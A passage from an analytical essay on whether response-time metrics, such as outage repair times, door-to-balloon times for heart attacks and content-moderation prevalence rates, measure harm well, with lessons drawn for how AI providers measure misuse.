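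He used outage records from three companies. He split each company's incidents at random into two halves, shortened every incident in one half, and compared the two averages. He repeated this many times with new random splits. Nash (2022) describes the method in *Rethinking Reliability*, and slides by Nash (2022) give the size of each data set. *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, an article by the software vendor Blameless, quotes the results.

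| Company | Incidents on record | Runs in which the improved half looked slower | Runs showing an improvement of at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 20% | 64% |

A manager at Company B who looked at the average would have concluded, two times in five, that a change had made things worse, even though it had shortened every outage in the half where it was applied. Davidovič concludes that such averages are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

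Most outages are short but a few last for days, so a group's average mostly reflects how many of the long ones it happens to include. The ten invented accounts from earlier, which took between 1 and 148 hours to restrict, have the same problem. If we split them at random into two groups of five and make every case in one group 10% faster, the group with the 148-hour case will still have the higher average. The improved group will therefore look slower half the time.

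Courtney Nash, a researcher at the software company Verica, repeated the exercise on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. The incidents came from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures. The VOID's first annual report, in 2021, covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. Verica announced that the database had grown to nearly 10,000 incidents by the second annual report, a year later.

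Nash found that the improved half looked slower in about a third of the simulation runs. In a later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, she described a version that cut every duration by 10%. The simulated improvements spread widely around the true 10% for almost every company. The exception was a company with thousands of incidents, and even its average was sometimes wrong. She added that the only way to get more data for the average is to have more outages.

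Verica's researchers wanted companies to stop using the measure. According to CSO, a trade magazine for security managers, they argued that the measure came from factories, where the same part wears out in the same way and takes about as long to replace each time. Software failures, by contrast, are mostly new to the people fixing them. CSO also reports that the 10% cut had no reliable effect on the average at any sample size. That claim seems too strong, because the error rate in Davidovič's largest data set was about half that in the other two.

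Nash also distrusts the start and stop times. Sometimes a person records them and sometimes a program does, and companies don't always correct them. One quarter's figures for Wistia, a video hosting company, looked very bad because updating some logs had taken 116 hours, though nobody there had been very worried about it.

She also compared the length of outages with the severity that companies had assigned to them, and found essentially no correlation, apart from a tiny one at two companies. This result may not rule out response times as a measure of harm, because companies send more engineers to their worst outages, which makes those outages shorter. Even if every extra hour does harm, severe outages could then last no longer than trivial ones. An AI provider that reads its most serious flags first would produce the same pattern.

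The argument about noise also depends on the number of cases. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. The hospitals had about 50,000 cases a year, so chance can't explain the one-third fall in their median over five years. Anthropic bans far more accounts in a day than Davidovič had incidents for any of his companies, so for ordinary bans a provider could detect even small changes.

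It couldn't do so for the cases people worry about most. A provider might investigate a few dozen credible plans for violence in a quarter, and an average over those would be at least as unreliable as Company B's. Laura de Vesine and Luck, two engineers at Datadog, make the same point about rare incidents in general in their 2025 talk, *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*. They warn that such averages create perverse incentives and lead to false conclusions, but concede that engineers can't just tell managers to stop measuring.

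Even with plenty of data, the average case is a poor guide to what victims go through. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, illustrates this with outages in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (2026). Suppose half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. With a typical skewed distribution, the average outage lasts just over an hour. But long outages affect more customers, so the outage a customer runs into lasts about six hours on average.

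The ten accounts had a mean time to restriction of 20 hours. But if each account sent scam messages at a steady rate until the provider closed it, the average message came from an account that stayed open for 114 hours. This is why Brooker dislikes averages that leave out the extreme cases, which make up most of what customers experience.

### Attacks that nobody contained

A case has a response time only if somebody closed it. Jérémy Canale illustrates the consequences with a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026). He planted 73 attacks in a simulated version of a large technology company's network and compared ways of responding to them.

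Under one policy, a human reviewed every alert. Under another, a language model classified the alerts first. If it classified an alert as an attack with high confidence, the system immediately isolated the affected account or machine. If it classified an alert as harmless, the system closed the alert. A human reviewed the rest.

Human review contained 32 of the attacks, at a median of 28.7 minutes, while automatic containment contained 17, at a median of 8.9 minutes. A company that switched to the automatic policy and published only the median would appear three times as fast, even though it stopped about half as many attacks. Attacks that the model misclassified as harmless had no containment time, so they couldn't raise the median.

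Counting all 73 attacks corrects the misleading impression. Neither policy contained half of them, so the median time to containment is "never" for both. Human review contained 44% of the attacks, and automatic containment contained 23%.

Whether the faster policy also led to more harm depends on how long an attack lasts if nobody stops it. By a rough calculation, attackers would have about 1,000 hours of access under human review and 1,350 under automatic containment if every contained attack lasted for the median time and each of the others ran for a day. But if attackers need less than about 50 minutes to finish, the automatic policy gives them less time in total, because it saves about 20 minutes on each attack it catches. Canale drew the reviewers' delays from an assumed distribution, so the exact break-even point isn't reliable. The calculation does show that a fast policy that misses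 many attacks can still be better against very quick ones.

Canale knew there were 73 attacks because he had planted them. A real provider knows only about the misuse it has found, so it can't calculate what share of all misuse it contained without estimating how much it missed.

### Counting harm by sampling

Social media companies can estimate what they missed. In April 2021 YouTube began publishing its violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. The rate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16% to 0.18%. Jennifer O'Connor, a director at YouTube, explained why the company preferred this measure to the time it takes to remove a video. A bad video might stay up for more than a day and get 100 views, while another gets thousands of views in a few hours before YouTube removes it. The second video was removed faster but probably did more harm.

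Facebook, now Meta, publishes a similar estimate that it calls prevalence. It first estimated prevalence for hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, at 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views.

To produce such a figure, a company draws a random sample of views, whether or not any detector flagged the content. Reviewers judge what the viewer saw, and the estimate is the share of views that showed rule-breaking content. Because the company samples views rather than posts, a post with a million views is a million times as likely to appear as a post with one. A post the detectors missed is as likely to appear as one they caught late, if both had the same number of views.

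The method requires reviewers to check many views. If the true rate is 0.17%, a sample of 10,000 views will contain about 17 violations, but chance could easily make that 9 or 25. To estimate the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, a company would have to review about 650,000 views. Meta reduces the work by sampling more heavily where it expects violations, then giving those views less weight. For example, if hate speech is more common in groups, reviewers might sample views there at ten times the usual rate and count each one a tenth as much.

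Most of the objections to response times don't apply to prevalence. A company can lower prevalence by catching more bad content, acting on it sooner, or showing it to fewer people, but not by speeding up cases that nobody would have seen. But the company still decides what counts as a violation. Meta narrowed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, so some posts that used to count towards prevalence no longer do, even if just as many people see them.

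The estimates also work poorly for the rarest content. For terrorist propaganda, for example, Meta has often found too few violations to give an estimate and has published only an upper limit, such as 0.05% of views. A sample of 6,000 views with no violations would justify that limit with 95% confidence, but the limit still allows for up to half a million views of violating content in every billion.

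AI companies can sample conversations in much the same way. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A provider could also estimate how often its model writes scam emails on request, including for accounts it never banned.

### What happened when New York published death rates

Cardiology also has a long-running outcome measure. Since the 1990s, New York State has published the death rates of PCI patients by hospital and by named cardiologist, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Deaths are the harm that matters here, and doctors can't easily miscount them, but they can choose not to treat a patient.

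Suppose a cardiologist treats 100 patients a year and expects one to die. If she accepts three more in cardiogenic shock, each with a one-in-three chance of dying, she should expect two deaths, so she may be tempted to turn them away. The state's adjustment is supposed to make up for the added risk, but her reputation depends on whether it does.

Craig Narins and colleagues surveyed New York's interventional cardiologists and published the results in 2005. About two thirds replied. Of those, 79% agreed that the published figures had influenced whether they treated individual patients, and 83% agreed that some patients who might benefit from PCI might not get it because of the figures.

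Those are opinions, and cardiologists who disliked the scheme had a reason to answer that way. But treatment records are consistent with their answers. Mauro Moscucci and colleagues compared PCI patients in New York in the late 1990s with those at a group of hospitals in Michigan, which had no such public reports. About 2.6% of the Michigan patients were in shock, compared with 0.4% in New York. New York's death rate was lower, at 0.83% against 1.54%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

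Michigan's patients might have differed from New York's for other reasons. Karen Joynt and colleagues made a better comparison in a 2012 study of older Americans with heart attacks. In 2010, about 38% of them received PCI in the three states that published results (New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania), compared with 43% in nearby states that didn't. Massachusetts began publishing partway through the study period. Its PCI rate was close to that of the non-reporting states before then and fell below theirs afterwards, which is hard to explain by a lasting difference between the states.

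The harm to patients is less certain. Joynt and colleagues found no clear difference in overall death rates between the two groups of states. Doctors may have mostly turned away patients whom PCI wouldn't have saved, or the extra deaths may have been too few to detect among all heart attack patients. In 2006 New York began leaving some patients in shock out of the published figures. PCI use for heart attack patients in shock then rose faster there than in comparison states, and deaths among them fell faster. That suggests the reports had led to deaths in the group with the most to gain from quick treatment.

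So publishing outcomes can distort care, just as publishing times can. An AI provider that had to publish the number of attacks involving its model could lower that number by refusing whole groups of customers. Security researchers would be an obvious group to refuse, because their requests look like hackers' requests and a few of them may be hackers.

### AI harms that are hard to count

New York at least knew how many patients had died, but the most serious harms from AI misuse are too rare for sampling to find. Suppose one conversation in ten million gives real help to someone planning an attack. A provider that reviewed a million random conversations would have a 90% chance of finding no such conversation, and it would need to review 30 million to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

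A classifier could read that many conversations, but even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would produce about a thousand false alarms for every real case. Human reviewers would then have to read all of these private conversations.

Violent attacks are so rare that by the time a count of them showed whether safeguards worked, nobody would be using the same model or, probably, the same company. If better safeguards cut attacks from two a year to one, the provider would need more than 20 years of data from before the change and another 20 from after it to have a good chance of showing, by the usual statistical standards, that the safeguards worked.

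It is also unclear which harms to count. The harm from a violent video on YouTube comes from watching it, so a reviewer can judge the exposure from the video alone. But the harm from a chatbot's answer happens outside the chat. A hacker may take some code from a chatbot, fix it with another company's model and combine it with tools from a criminal forum. The hospital whose files he encrypts won't know where any of it came from. Even if investigators recover the chat, they have to guess whether he could have carried out the attack without the chatbot's help.

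Harm that a provider prevented is even harder to count. If a company bans a fraudster after an hour, he may give up, open another account or move to a competitor. If he moves to a competitor, the provider counts fewer victims, but the total number stays the same.

An outcome count based on a provider's own records would also reward the provider for detecting fewer attacks. If it switched off half its detectors, its published figures would improve unless the police or the victims traced the missed attacks back to its model. New York's hospitals, by contrast, couldn't hide a death by keeping worse records, because the state could check those records against other sources.

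## Did faster heart-attack treatment save lives?

American hospitals offered nearly ideal conditions for supporters of response times to show that the measure works. Hospitals used the same definition of the wait for treatment, the government published the results, and the median wait fell by a third in five years. If acting faster prevents harm, fewer patients should have died. Cardiologists have argued since at least 2010 about whether fewer did. This is the first factual point on which supporters and critics of response times disagree.

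### Shorter waits and the same death rate

Daniel Menees, Hitinder Gurm and colleagues published the best-known study of the question in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2013. They examined 96,738 admissions for primary PCI at 515 American hospitals between July 2005 and June 2009 (95,007 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch). The American College of Cardiology, which runs the registry they used, gives these results for the first and last years:

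| | July 2005–June 2006 | July 2008–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Median door-to-balloon time | 83 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Treated within 90 minutes | 59.7% | 83.1% |
| Deaths in hospital | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Deaths in hospital, adjusted for patients' risk | 5.0% | 4.7% |

The differences in deaths were small and could easily be due to chance, and deaths within 30 days also didn't change significantly. CardioExchange's *Too Much Emphasis on Door-to-Balloon Time?* (2013) quotes the conclusion that the findings "raise questions" about door-to-balloon time as a main focus of public reporting.

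Gurm had already worked on a Michigan study with a similar result. Flynn, Moscucci and colleagues (2010), in *Trends in door-to-balloon time and mortality*, followed 8,771 patients there from 2003 to 2008. The median time fell from 113 minutes to 76, and the share treated in under 90 minutes rose from 28.5% to 67.2%. The death rate in hospital stayed between 4.0% and 4.7% until 2007 and fell to 3.6% in 2008, with no significant trend. The ratio of actual deaths to the number expected among patients that ill was 1.00 in 2003 and 0.95 in 2008.

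On the mortality curve that Rathore and colleagues estimated, cutting the time to treatment from 83 minutes to 67 prevents about 4 deaths per 1,000 patients. With the roughly 24,000 admissions a year in the Menees study, chance alone can shift the difference between two years' death rates by almost 4 per 1,000 in either direction. The adjusted death rate fell by 3 per 1,000. By this rough calculation, the study could easily have missed the predicted benefit, and its adjusted figures are compatible with a benefit of that size.

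The Michigan study was much smaller. Rathore's curve predicts that deaths there would have fallen by about a quarter. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ratios, 0.74 to 1.26 in 2003 and 0.77 to 1.13 in 2008, are wide enough to include a fall of that size. So the two studies are weak evidence that faster treatment doesn't save lives, though they make a benefit much larger than the curve predicts unlikely.

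John Gordon Harold, the American College of Cardiology's president in 2013, replied that short-term mortality was not the only goal. Patients treated sooner lose less heart muscle, he said, which helps their recovery and quality of life. That is plausible, but an earlier president had made a different claim in 2011, when he credited the campaign with saving lives. Researchers would have to test Harold's claim by measuring heart function, since a patient who leaves hospital with a badly scarred heart still counts as a survivor.

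### A changing group of patients

Harlan Krumholz, a leader of the campaign, suspected that the death rate had stayed flat because hospitals were giving primary PCI to a different mix of patients. He pointed out that the number of people getting the procedure had grown rapidly, and that deaths among all heart attack patients, including those who never had it, were falling.

He and several colleagues tested this idea on a longer run of data from the same registry in *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention* (Nallamothu, Normand et al., 2015). They analysed 150,116 procedures at 423 hospitals from 2005 to 2011, leaving out transferred patients, door-to-balloon times under 15 minutes or over three hours, and hospitals that hadn't reported consistently. The median time fell from 86 minutes to 63, but risk-adjusted deaths in hospital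 rose from 4.7% to 5.3%, just short of statistical significance. Among patients aged 65 or over, risk-adjusted deaths within six months rose from 12.9% to 14.4%, which chance is unlikely to explain.

The statistical model separated each patient's waiting time from the general change in risk over the years. Patients who waited less were more likely to survive throughout the period. Each 10-minute reduction in waiting time was associated with 8% lower odds of dying in hospital and 6% lower odds of dying within six months.

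A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 12% of high-risk patients and 3% of low-risk patients die. Faster care then cuts each rate by a tenth, while the share of patients who are high-risk grows from 20% to 25%.

| | High-risk share | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | Overall deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 12% | 3% | 4.8% |
| After, with faster care | 25% | 10.8% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
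| After, if care had not become faster | 25% | 12% | 3% | 5.3% |

Faster care saves about five lives per 1,000 patients here, but the published death rate barely changes. Concluding from the flat rate that speed doesn't help individual patients would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among group averages also holds for the people in the groups.

The mix of patients probably did change about that much. Brahmajee Nallamothu estimated in an interview that the share of STEMI patients getting primary PCI instead of clot-dissolving drugs had doubled over the decade (Ryan, 2014, *Resolving the Questions About Door-to-Balloon Times*). The number of PCI patients at the hospitals in his study grew by 55%. With that growth, the high-risk share in the example would reach 25% if about a third of the additional patients were high-risk.

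Faster treatment can also bring sicker patients into the figures. Suppose 1,010 patients reach a group of hospitals, 10 of them die while waiting for the catheter team, and 48 of the other 1,000 die after PCI. The hospitals then get faster, all 1,010 patients have PCI, and five of the extra ten die after it, along with the same 48. Total deaths fall from 58 to 53, but the death rate after PCI rises from 4.8% to 5.2%. Nallamothu thought something like this had happened, and he credited the name "survivor cohort" effect to the Danish cardiologist Christian Juhl Terkelsen and colleagues.

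The mix of patients can also make a health service look better than it is. In South Korea, median door-to-balloon time fell from 72 minutes in 2008 to 60 in 2018, and *The Korea Acute Myocardial Infarction Registry* reports that deaths within a year of a heart attack fell by about 39%. According to the article, part of this improvement probably comes from patients who arrived earlier with milder attacks, and from more sensitive blood tests.

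An AI provider would have the same difficulty. If it starts catching skilled hackers as well as clumsy spammers, the average harm per banned account will rise even if it bans every account sooner.

### Whether the waiting causes the deaths

The changing mix of patients doesn't fully reconcile the figures. In the invented example, a researcher who knew which patients were high-risk could compare patients with similar risk and see the improvement. Nallamothu and colleagues adjusted for the differences between patients that the registry recorded, and mortality still went up, so the extra risk must have come from something the registry didn't record.

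If every 10 minutes saved cuts the odds of death by 8%, a 23-minute improvement should have lowered the death rate from 4.7% to about 3.9%. Instead, it was 5.3%. Patients' unrecorded risk would have had to rise by more than a third in six years to explain the difference. That could have happened, since registry forms are a poor record of how close to death patients looked on arrival. If the true benefit of speed were half as large, a rise of about a quarter would be enough. Nallamothu told Ryan that his group had resolved the contradiction "at least partially", which seems right.

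The 8% is probably too high, because sicker patients take longer to treat, as they did in Rathore's study. Lee, Jollis and colleagues studied 74,372 American patients from 2019 to 2021 in *Characteristic and Outcomes of Patients with ST-segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*. Hospitals attributed delays in almost a quarter of the cases to something other than their own organisation, most often that the patient's heart had stopped or that the patient needed a breathing tube. The patients with these delays were older, were more often in heart failure or shock, and died far more often than the rest.

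More recent data have the same weakness. *Treatment Time and In-Hospital Mortality Among Patients With ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Jollis, Granger and colleagues, 2022) covered 114,871 patients at 648 American hospitals between 2018 and 2021. The targets in this table are 90 minutes from the paramedics' first contact for ambulance patients, 90 minutes from arrival for walk-in patients, and 120 minutes from arrival at the first hospital for transferred patients.

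| How patients arrived | Median time from symptoms to PCI | Deaths in hospital, on target | Deaths in hospital, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By ambulance | 148 minutes | 3.3% | 12.1% |
| On foot or by car | 195 minutes | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| By transfer from another hospital | 240 minutes | 4.3% | 14.2% |

After adjustment, patients treated within the target time still had less than half the odds of dying. But the nearly fourfold difference in deaths between ambulance patients treated before and after 90 minutes is too large to be due mainly to treatment time. On Rathore's curve, deaths only triple as the wait rises from 60 minutes to four hours. Laura Murphy, who reviewed the study for other doctors, also concluded that complications had confounded the comparison by delaying care.

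The table also shows that people who made their own way to hospital typically had their artery reopened 47 minutes later than people who came by ambulance, yet fewer of them died. People having the worst heart attacks are more likely to call an ambulance, so this doesn't show that the delay helped.

Sicker patients wait longer for treatment, but this doesn't distort a national trend, which counts fast and slow patients together in every year. The trend does reflect everything else that changed over those years, including the kinds of stent doctors used and the patients they accepted. Comparing patients from the same period removes most of those changes, but the results are again distorted because sicker patients wait longer. A trial that randomly delayed treatment for some patients would avoid both problems, but no ethics committee would approve it.

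Comparing hospitals is a useful compromise because a cardiac arrest can delay one patient's treatment, whereas a hospital's overall record depends more on how it organises its work. Sammour, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Variability in Processes of Care and Outcomes Among Patients With STEMI*, compared hospitals using data on 73,826 American patients treated between 2020 and 2022. Patients who were not treated within the target time had 2.21 times the odds of dying compared with those who were. But among all patients who went directly to a hospital, including both those treated on time and those treated late, patients at slow hospitals had only 1.16 times the odds of dying compared with patients at fast ones.

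The drop from 2.21 to 1.16 doesn't show how much of the link came from sickness, because slow and fast hospitals alike treat many patients on time and many late. A hospital a quarter of the way up the ranking treated 51% of its direct arrivals on time, and one three quarters of the way up treated 69%. If missing the target multiplied the odds of death by 2.21, patients at the slower of these two hospitals would have only about 1.15 times the same odds as patients at the faster one. That is close to 1.16, so the hospital comparison is consistent with a large effect of speed.

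The estimate is also consistent with almost no effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.34. Hospitals that treat heart attacks faster may also be better at the rest of cardiac care, which would make the benefit of speed look larger than it is.

Faster treatment probably did save lives, though fewer than the patient-level figures imply, and many of those saved were probably patients in shock. The current American guideline, the *2025 ACC/AHA/ACEP/NAEMSP/SCAI Guideline* (Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2025), cites a study of patients in shock in which each 10 minutes of delay beyond the first hour after first medical contact was associated with 3 or 4 more deaths per 100. If one patient in ten is in shock, deaths in this group alone would add 3 or 4 per 1,000 patients overall for each 10 minutes of delay. This figure is also likely to be too high, because the sickest patients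 in shock may have waited longest.

An AI provider's own records would mislead in the same way if complicated cases both took longer to investigate and did more harm. But a provider, unlike a hospital, could randomly choose routine spam flags to review an hour sooner than usual, then compare how many people the spammers in each group went on to contact, including from replacement accounts.

### The hospital door starts the clock late

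Another explanation Menees and Gurm offered for their result was that door-to-balloon time had become too small a part of the delay. Heart muscle dies throughout the total ischaemic time, which runs from the start of symptoms to the reopening of the artery. The patient may spend most of that time at home, in an ambulance or at a hospital that can't perform PCI.

If the total delay before treatment is 200 minutes, which is typical of the patients in Jollis's study, saving 16 minutes after arrival shortens it by 8%. Those minutes also come late, when less muscle is left to save. In the dog experiments by Reimer and Jennings, about 30% of the threatened heart wall died between 40 minutes and six hours of blockage. At that average rate, treating a patient 16 minutes sooner would save about 1.5% of the threatened wall. A patient who arrives half an hour after the first pain could gain much more,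 and one who arrives after five hours would probably gain less.

Total ischaemic time is closer to the harm, but it is a poor measure of a hospital. Patients often can't say exactly when the pain began, and hospitals have little control over how long people wait before calling for help. (AI providers may have an advantage here. Once a provider has identified an abusive account, it can search the logs for the first harmful request, provided it has kept them.)

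Terkelsen, Sørensen and colleagues (2010), in *System delay and mortality among patients with STEMI*, proposed an intermediate measure called system delay. It runs from the patient's first contact with the health service to the start of treatment to reopen the artery. It leaves out the time before the patient seeks help but includes the ambulance journey and any transfer between hospitals. They studied 6,209 patients in western Denmark who travelled by ambulance and had primary PCI between 2002 and 2008, with a median follow-up of 3.4 years.

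| System delay | Patients | Long-term mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 minutes | 347 | 15.4% |
| 61–120 minutes | 2,643 | 23.3% |
| 121–180 minutes | 2,092 | 28.1% |
| 181–360 minutes | 1,127 | 30.8% |

Mortality doubled from the top row to the bottom. After the researchers adjusted for other predictors of death, each extra hour of delay was associated with a 10% higher risk of death, or about a third higher over three hours. Much of the raw difference therefore came from differences between the patients rather than from the delay, and the patients probably also differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

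The Danish estimate of 10% an hour is also far lower than the American one. At 8% per 10 minutes, an hour's delay would raise the odds of dying in hospital by about 65%. The gap is partly due to the two figures measuring different things, and many deaths in the years after a heart attack have nothing to do with the original delay. But if the Danish figure also applied to deaths in hospital, the 16 minutes that American hospitals saved would have lowered their death rate from 4.8% to 4.7%, the same change as in Menees's unadjusted figures.

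The strongest argument for starting the clock earlier came from the transferred patients. CardioExchange's *Door to Balloon (D2B) Time* (2010) points out that, in the Danish data, these patients had a shorter median door-to-balloon time than those who went straight to a PCI centre, at 29 minutes against 39. Their system delay was much longer, at 240 minutes against 172. Judged by door-to-balloon time, their service looked better even though they had waited over an hour longer. This was because the PCI centre could prepare while they were on the road, and the door-to-balloon clock started only when they arrived.

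In a passage quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, Terkelsen's group argued that system delay works as a performance measure because it covers both groups and includes only time that the health service can change. It also prevents one part of the service from looking better while another gets worse. *Trends in treatment delays for patients with acute ST-elevation myocardial infarction* (Helve, Viikilä and colleagues, 2014) compared patients at a Helsinki hospital in 2007–2008 and 2011–2012. The median ambulance delay fell from 81 minutes to 67, while the median door-to-balloon time rose from 33 to 48. The hospital's figure alone would have suggested that the service had become much slower, but the 14-minute fall in ambulance delay was almost as large as the 15-minute rise at the hospital.

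The death rates remain puzzling even when delay is measured from the start of symptoms. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a review of treatment delays, suggests that American mortality stayed flat because door-to-balloon time, which starts at hospital arrival, is only a fraction of total ischaemic time, which starts with the symptoms. But *Annual Trends in Total Ischemic Time and One-Year Fatalities*, which covers 70,093 patients in a national registry from 2006 to 2013, found that total ischaemic time fell from 268 minutes to 230 while deaths within a year rose from 7.1% to 10.8%. Individual patients with longer delays still had a higher risk, and the patients had become sicker over the period. Leaving out the time before hospital arrival can't explain that rise in deaths, so the changing mix of patients, or something else that got worse, must be part of the answer.

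### First medical contact as the new start

In their 2013 guideline, the American heart societies made first medical contact the standard starting point for measuring time to treatment, and the 2025 guideline keeps it. The target is now 90 minutes from first medical contact to the use of the first device in the artery, or 120 minutes for patients who need a transfer. If the team expects to miss the 120-minute target, the guideline recommends clot-dissolving drugs for patients within 12 hours of their first symptoms, unless the drugs would be unsafe for them. Because the 120-minute target also helps determine which treatment a patient gets, the team has a reason to estimate the delay honestly.

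The definition of "first medical contact" depends on how the patient reaches hospital. Lee and colleagues explain that the clock starts when paramedics first assess a patient who calls an ambulance, and at the hospital door for someone who walks in. For a transferred patient, it starts at the first hospital's door. The change therefore doesn't affect the measured time for people who walk into a PCI hospital. For patients who come by ambulance, the measure now includes the drive to hospital but still excludes the ambulance's journey to the patient.

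Hospitals reported treating 91% of patients within 90 minutes in 2010, but Sammour and colleagues found that only 59.5% of direct arrivals met the 90-minute target in 2020–2022. Much of this apparent drop may come from starting the clock earlier. But Rao and colleagues also report a real decline in recent years, which they attribute partly to the pandemic and to staff shortages in ambulance services and hospitals.

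The results for transferred patients depend heavily on which patients the researchers count. Sammour and colleagues found that 50.3% of transferred patients met the 120-minute target, while Jollis and colleagues, using the same registry for an overlapping period, found that 17% did. Sammour's group included only patients who had primary PCI, which may explain some of the difference.

The variation between hospitals suggests that many could still improve. Among hospitals receiving transfers, the middle half treated between 32.5% and 66.9% of those patients on time. Rural hospitals did about as well as urban ones, and hospitals that performed few primary PCIs had similar outcomes to those that performed many. *STEMI Treatment Delays Persist, Associated With Worse Outcomes* (2025), a summary from the American College of Cardiology, quotes the cardiologist Roxana Mehran's view that preparation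 and coordination matter more than geography.

During the pandemic, waiting times and deaths rose together. Between spring 2018 and early 2021, the median time to treatment in Jollis's study rose from 86 minutes to 91, and deaths in hospital rose from 5.6% to 8.7%, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. On Rathore's curve, five extra minutes would cause one or two additional deaths per 1,000 patients, but the actual increase was 31 per 1,000. Nearly all of it must have had other causes, such as patients being afraid to come in and hospitals running out of intensive care beds.

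*Treatment Times and In-Hospital Mortality Among Patients with ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2025) examines each pandemic wave separately, using data on 72,516 patients from the same registry. Patients were at higher risk than before and waited longer for treatment. Adjusted mortality was higher during the second wave in the South and Midwest, but overall in-hospital mortality was lower than the researchers' model had predicted.

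Ocean University Medical Center in New Jersey has since recovered the time it lost. Its door-to-balloon time averaged about 60 minutes before the pandemic, reached 73 in early 2022 and was back to 60 by August 2023. AJMC's *Acute Heart Attack Care Faces Prolonged Challenges Post COVID-19* (2023) describes how the hospital retrained its staff, ran regular drills and worked with ambulance crews. This is one hospital's account of its own work, and it includes no data on deaths.

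In an editorial on Jollis's study, the Harvard cardiologists Oseran and Yeh asked whether further cuts in treatment time had reached "the point of diminishing returns". That may be true of the time inside a well-run hospital, but the time before arrival can be far longer. Bychowski, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction treatment*, compared 480 patients at one centre in Gdańsk before and during the pandemic. The median time from admission to passing a wire through the blockage rose from 92 to 115 minutes, while the median time from first symptoms to the hospital door rose from three hours to five.

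*Infarto agudo* (Czubaj, 2026) reports that 62% of heart attack patients in Argentina's largest available registry are treated outside the recommended times, and that mortality is not improving. The main causes of delay are that patients seek help late and hospitals are slow to transfer them.

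## How reported treatment times improved without faster treatment

American hospitals treated heart attacks faster after 2005, but the published figures overstate the improvement. Medicare let hospitals leave out some of the patients who waited longest, and hospitals left out more of them over the years. Critics of response times can therefore object, separately from the argument about deaths, that a published time can improve even if nobody gets treatment sooner.

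### Who counted and who didn't

The National Quality Forum's *Primary PCI received within 90 minutes of Hospital Arrival* is a form that Medicare's agency submitted in 2010 to keep the Forum's endorsement of this measure. According to the form, hospitals left out patients who came from another hospital, patients in clinical trials and patients who had already received clot-dissolving drugs. They also left out anyone who missed the 90 minutes if a doctor or senior nurse had written down an acceptable reason for the delay.

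It is often fair to leave a delay out of the reported time. A patient may refuse PCI at first, or his heart may stop in the emergency department. A doctor may suspect a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. A tear can look like a heart attack, and the blood thinners used in PCI could make it fatal. If the time spent on a scan to rule out a tear counted against the hospital, the doctor would have a reason to skip the scan.

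The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, told the clerks who compiled the figures which reasons for delay to accept. Under its *Reason for Delay in PCI*, they could accept a patient's wish to wait for his family and a priest, but not a wait for the catheter team, a broken machine or a second doctor's opinion. The clerks had to find a note of both the delay and its cause, and they weren't supposed to infer either from the sequence of events.

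The exclusion for delays could only help a hospital, because the Joint Commission's *Primary PCI Received Within 90 Minutes of Hospital Arrival* applied it only to patients treated after the 90-minute target. If a patient's heart stopped and the team still opened the artery in 84 minutes, the case counted as a success, but if the team took 94 minutes, the case could be excluded. The Commission also suggested that software could ask clerks for a reason only when the time was over 90 minutes. A discharge summary was acceptable evidence, so a doctor could write down the reason after the hospital knew it had missed the target.

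Registry data give an idea of the effect. Swaminathan, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Nonsystem Reasons for Delay in Door-to-Balloon Time and Associated In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 82,678 American patients from January 2009 to June 2011. Hospitals reported a delay caused by the patient's condition or choices, rather than by the hospital, for 14.7% of them. Cardiovascular Business' *Putting D2B on ‘pause’* adds that 53% of those patients waited more than 90 minutes, compared with 13% of the others. Out of 1,000 such patients, the share treated on time depends on who counts:

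| Patients counted | Number | On time | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 811 | 81% |
| Only those without a patient-related delay | 853 | 742 | 87% |
| Everyone except late patients with a patient-related delay | 922 | 811 | 88% |

The last row follows Medicare's rule, which gives the highest score because it counts difficult patients only if the hospital treated them on time.

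### How much of the improvement was real

The rules on which patients to count also changed while hospitals were improving. Cardiovascular Business reports that from 2006 hospitals could exclude patients whose treatment was delayed for a nonclinical reason. According to the National Quality Forum filing, at one stage any reason a doctor had written down was accepted, even that no catheter room or staff were available. Medicare stopped accepting such reasons for patients discharged from April 2007, and the agency that runs it believed this had greatly reduced the number of wrongly excluded patients.

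Medicare then relaxed another part of the rule. Hospitals had complained that they were failing the measure when a patient's heart had stopped and the doctor hadn't written that this caused the delay. Medicare agreed that the connection was obvious and began to exclude these patients automatically if they were treated late.

*A Hospital-Wide System to Ensure Rapid Treatment Time* (Khot, Johnson-Wood and colleagues, 2015) cites national figures for the share of patients treated within 90 minutes, which rose from 44.2% in 2005 to 91.4% in 2010. Hospitals excluded 3.7% of patients for acceptable delays in 2005 and 8.1% in 2010. If every excluded patient was treated late, including them would lower the share treated within 90 minutes to about 43% in 2005 and about 84% in 2010. The improvement would then be 41 percentage points instead of 47, so this exclusion can explain only a small part of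 it.

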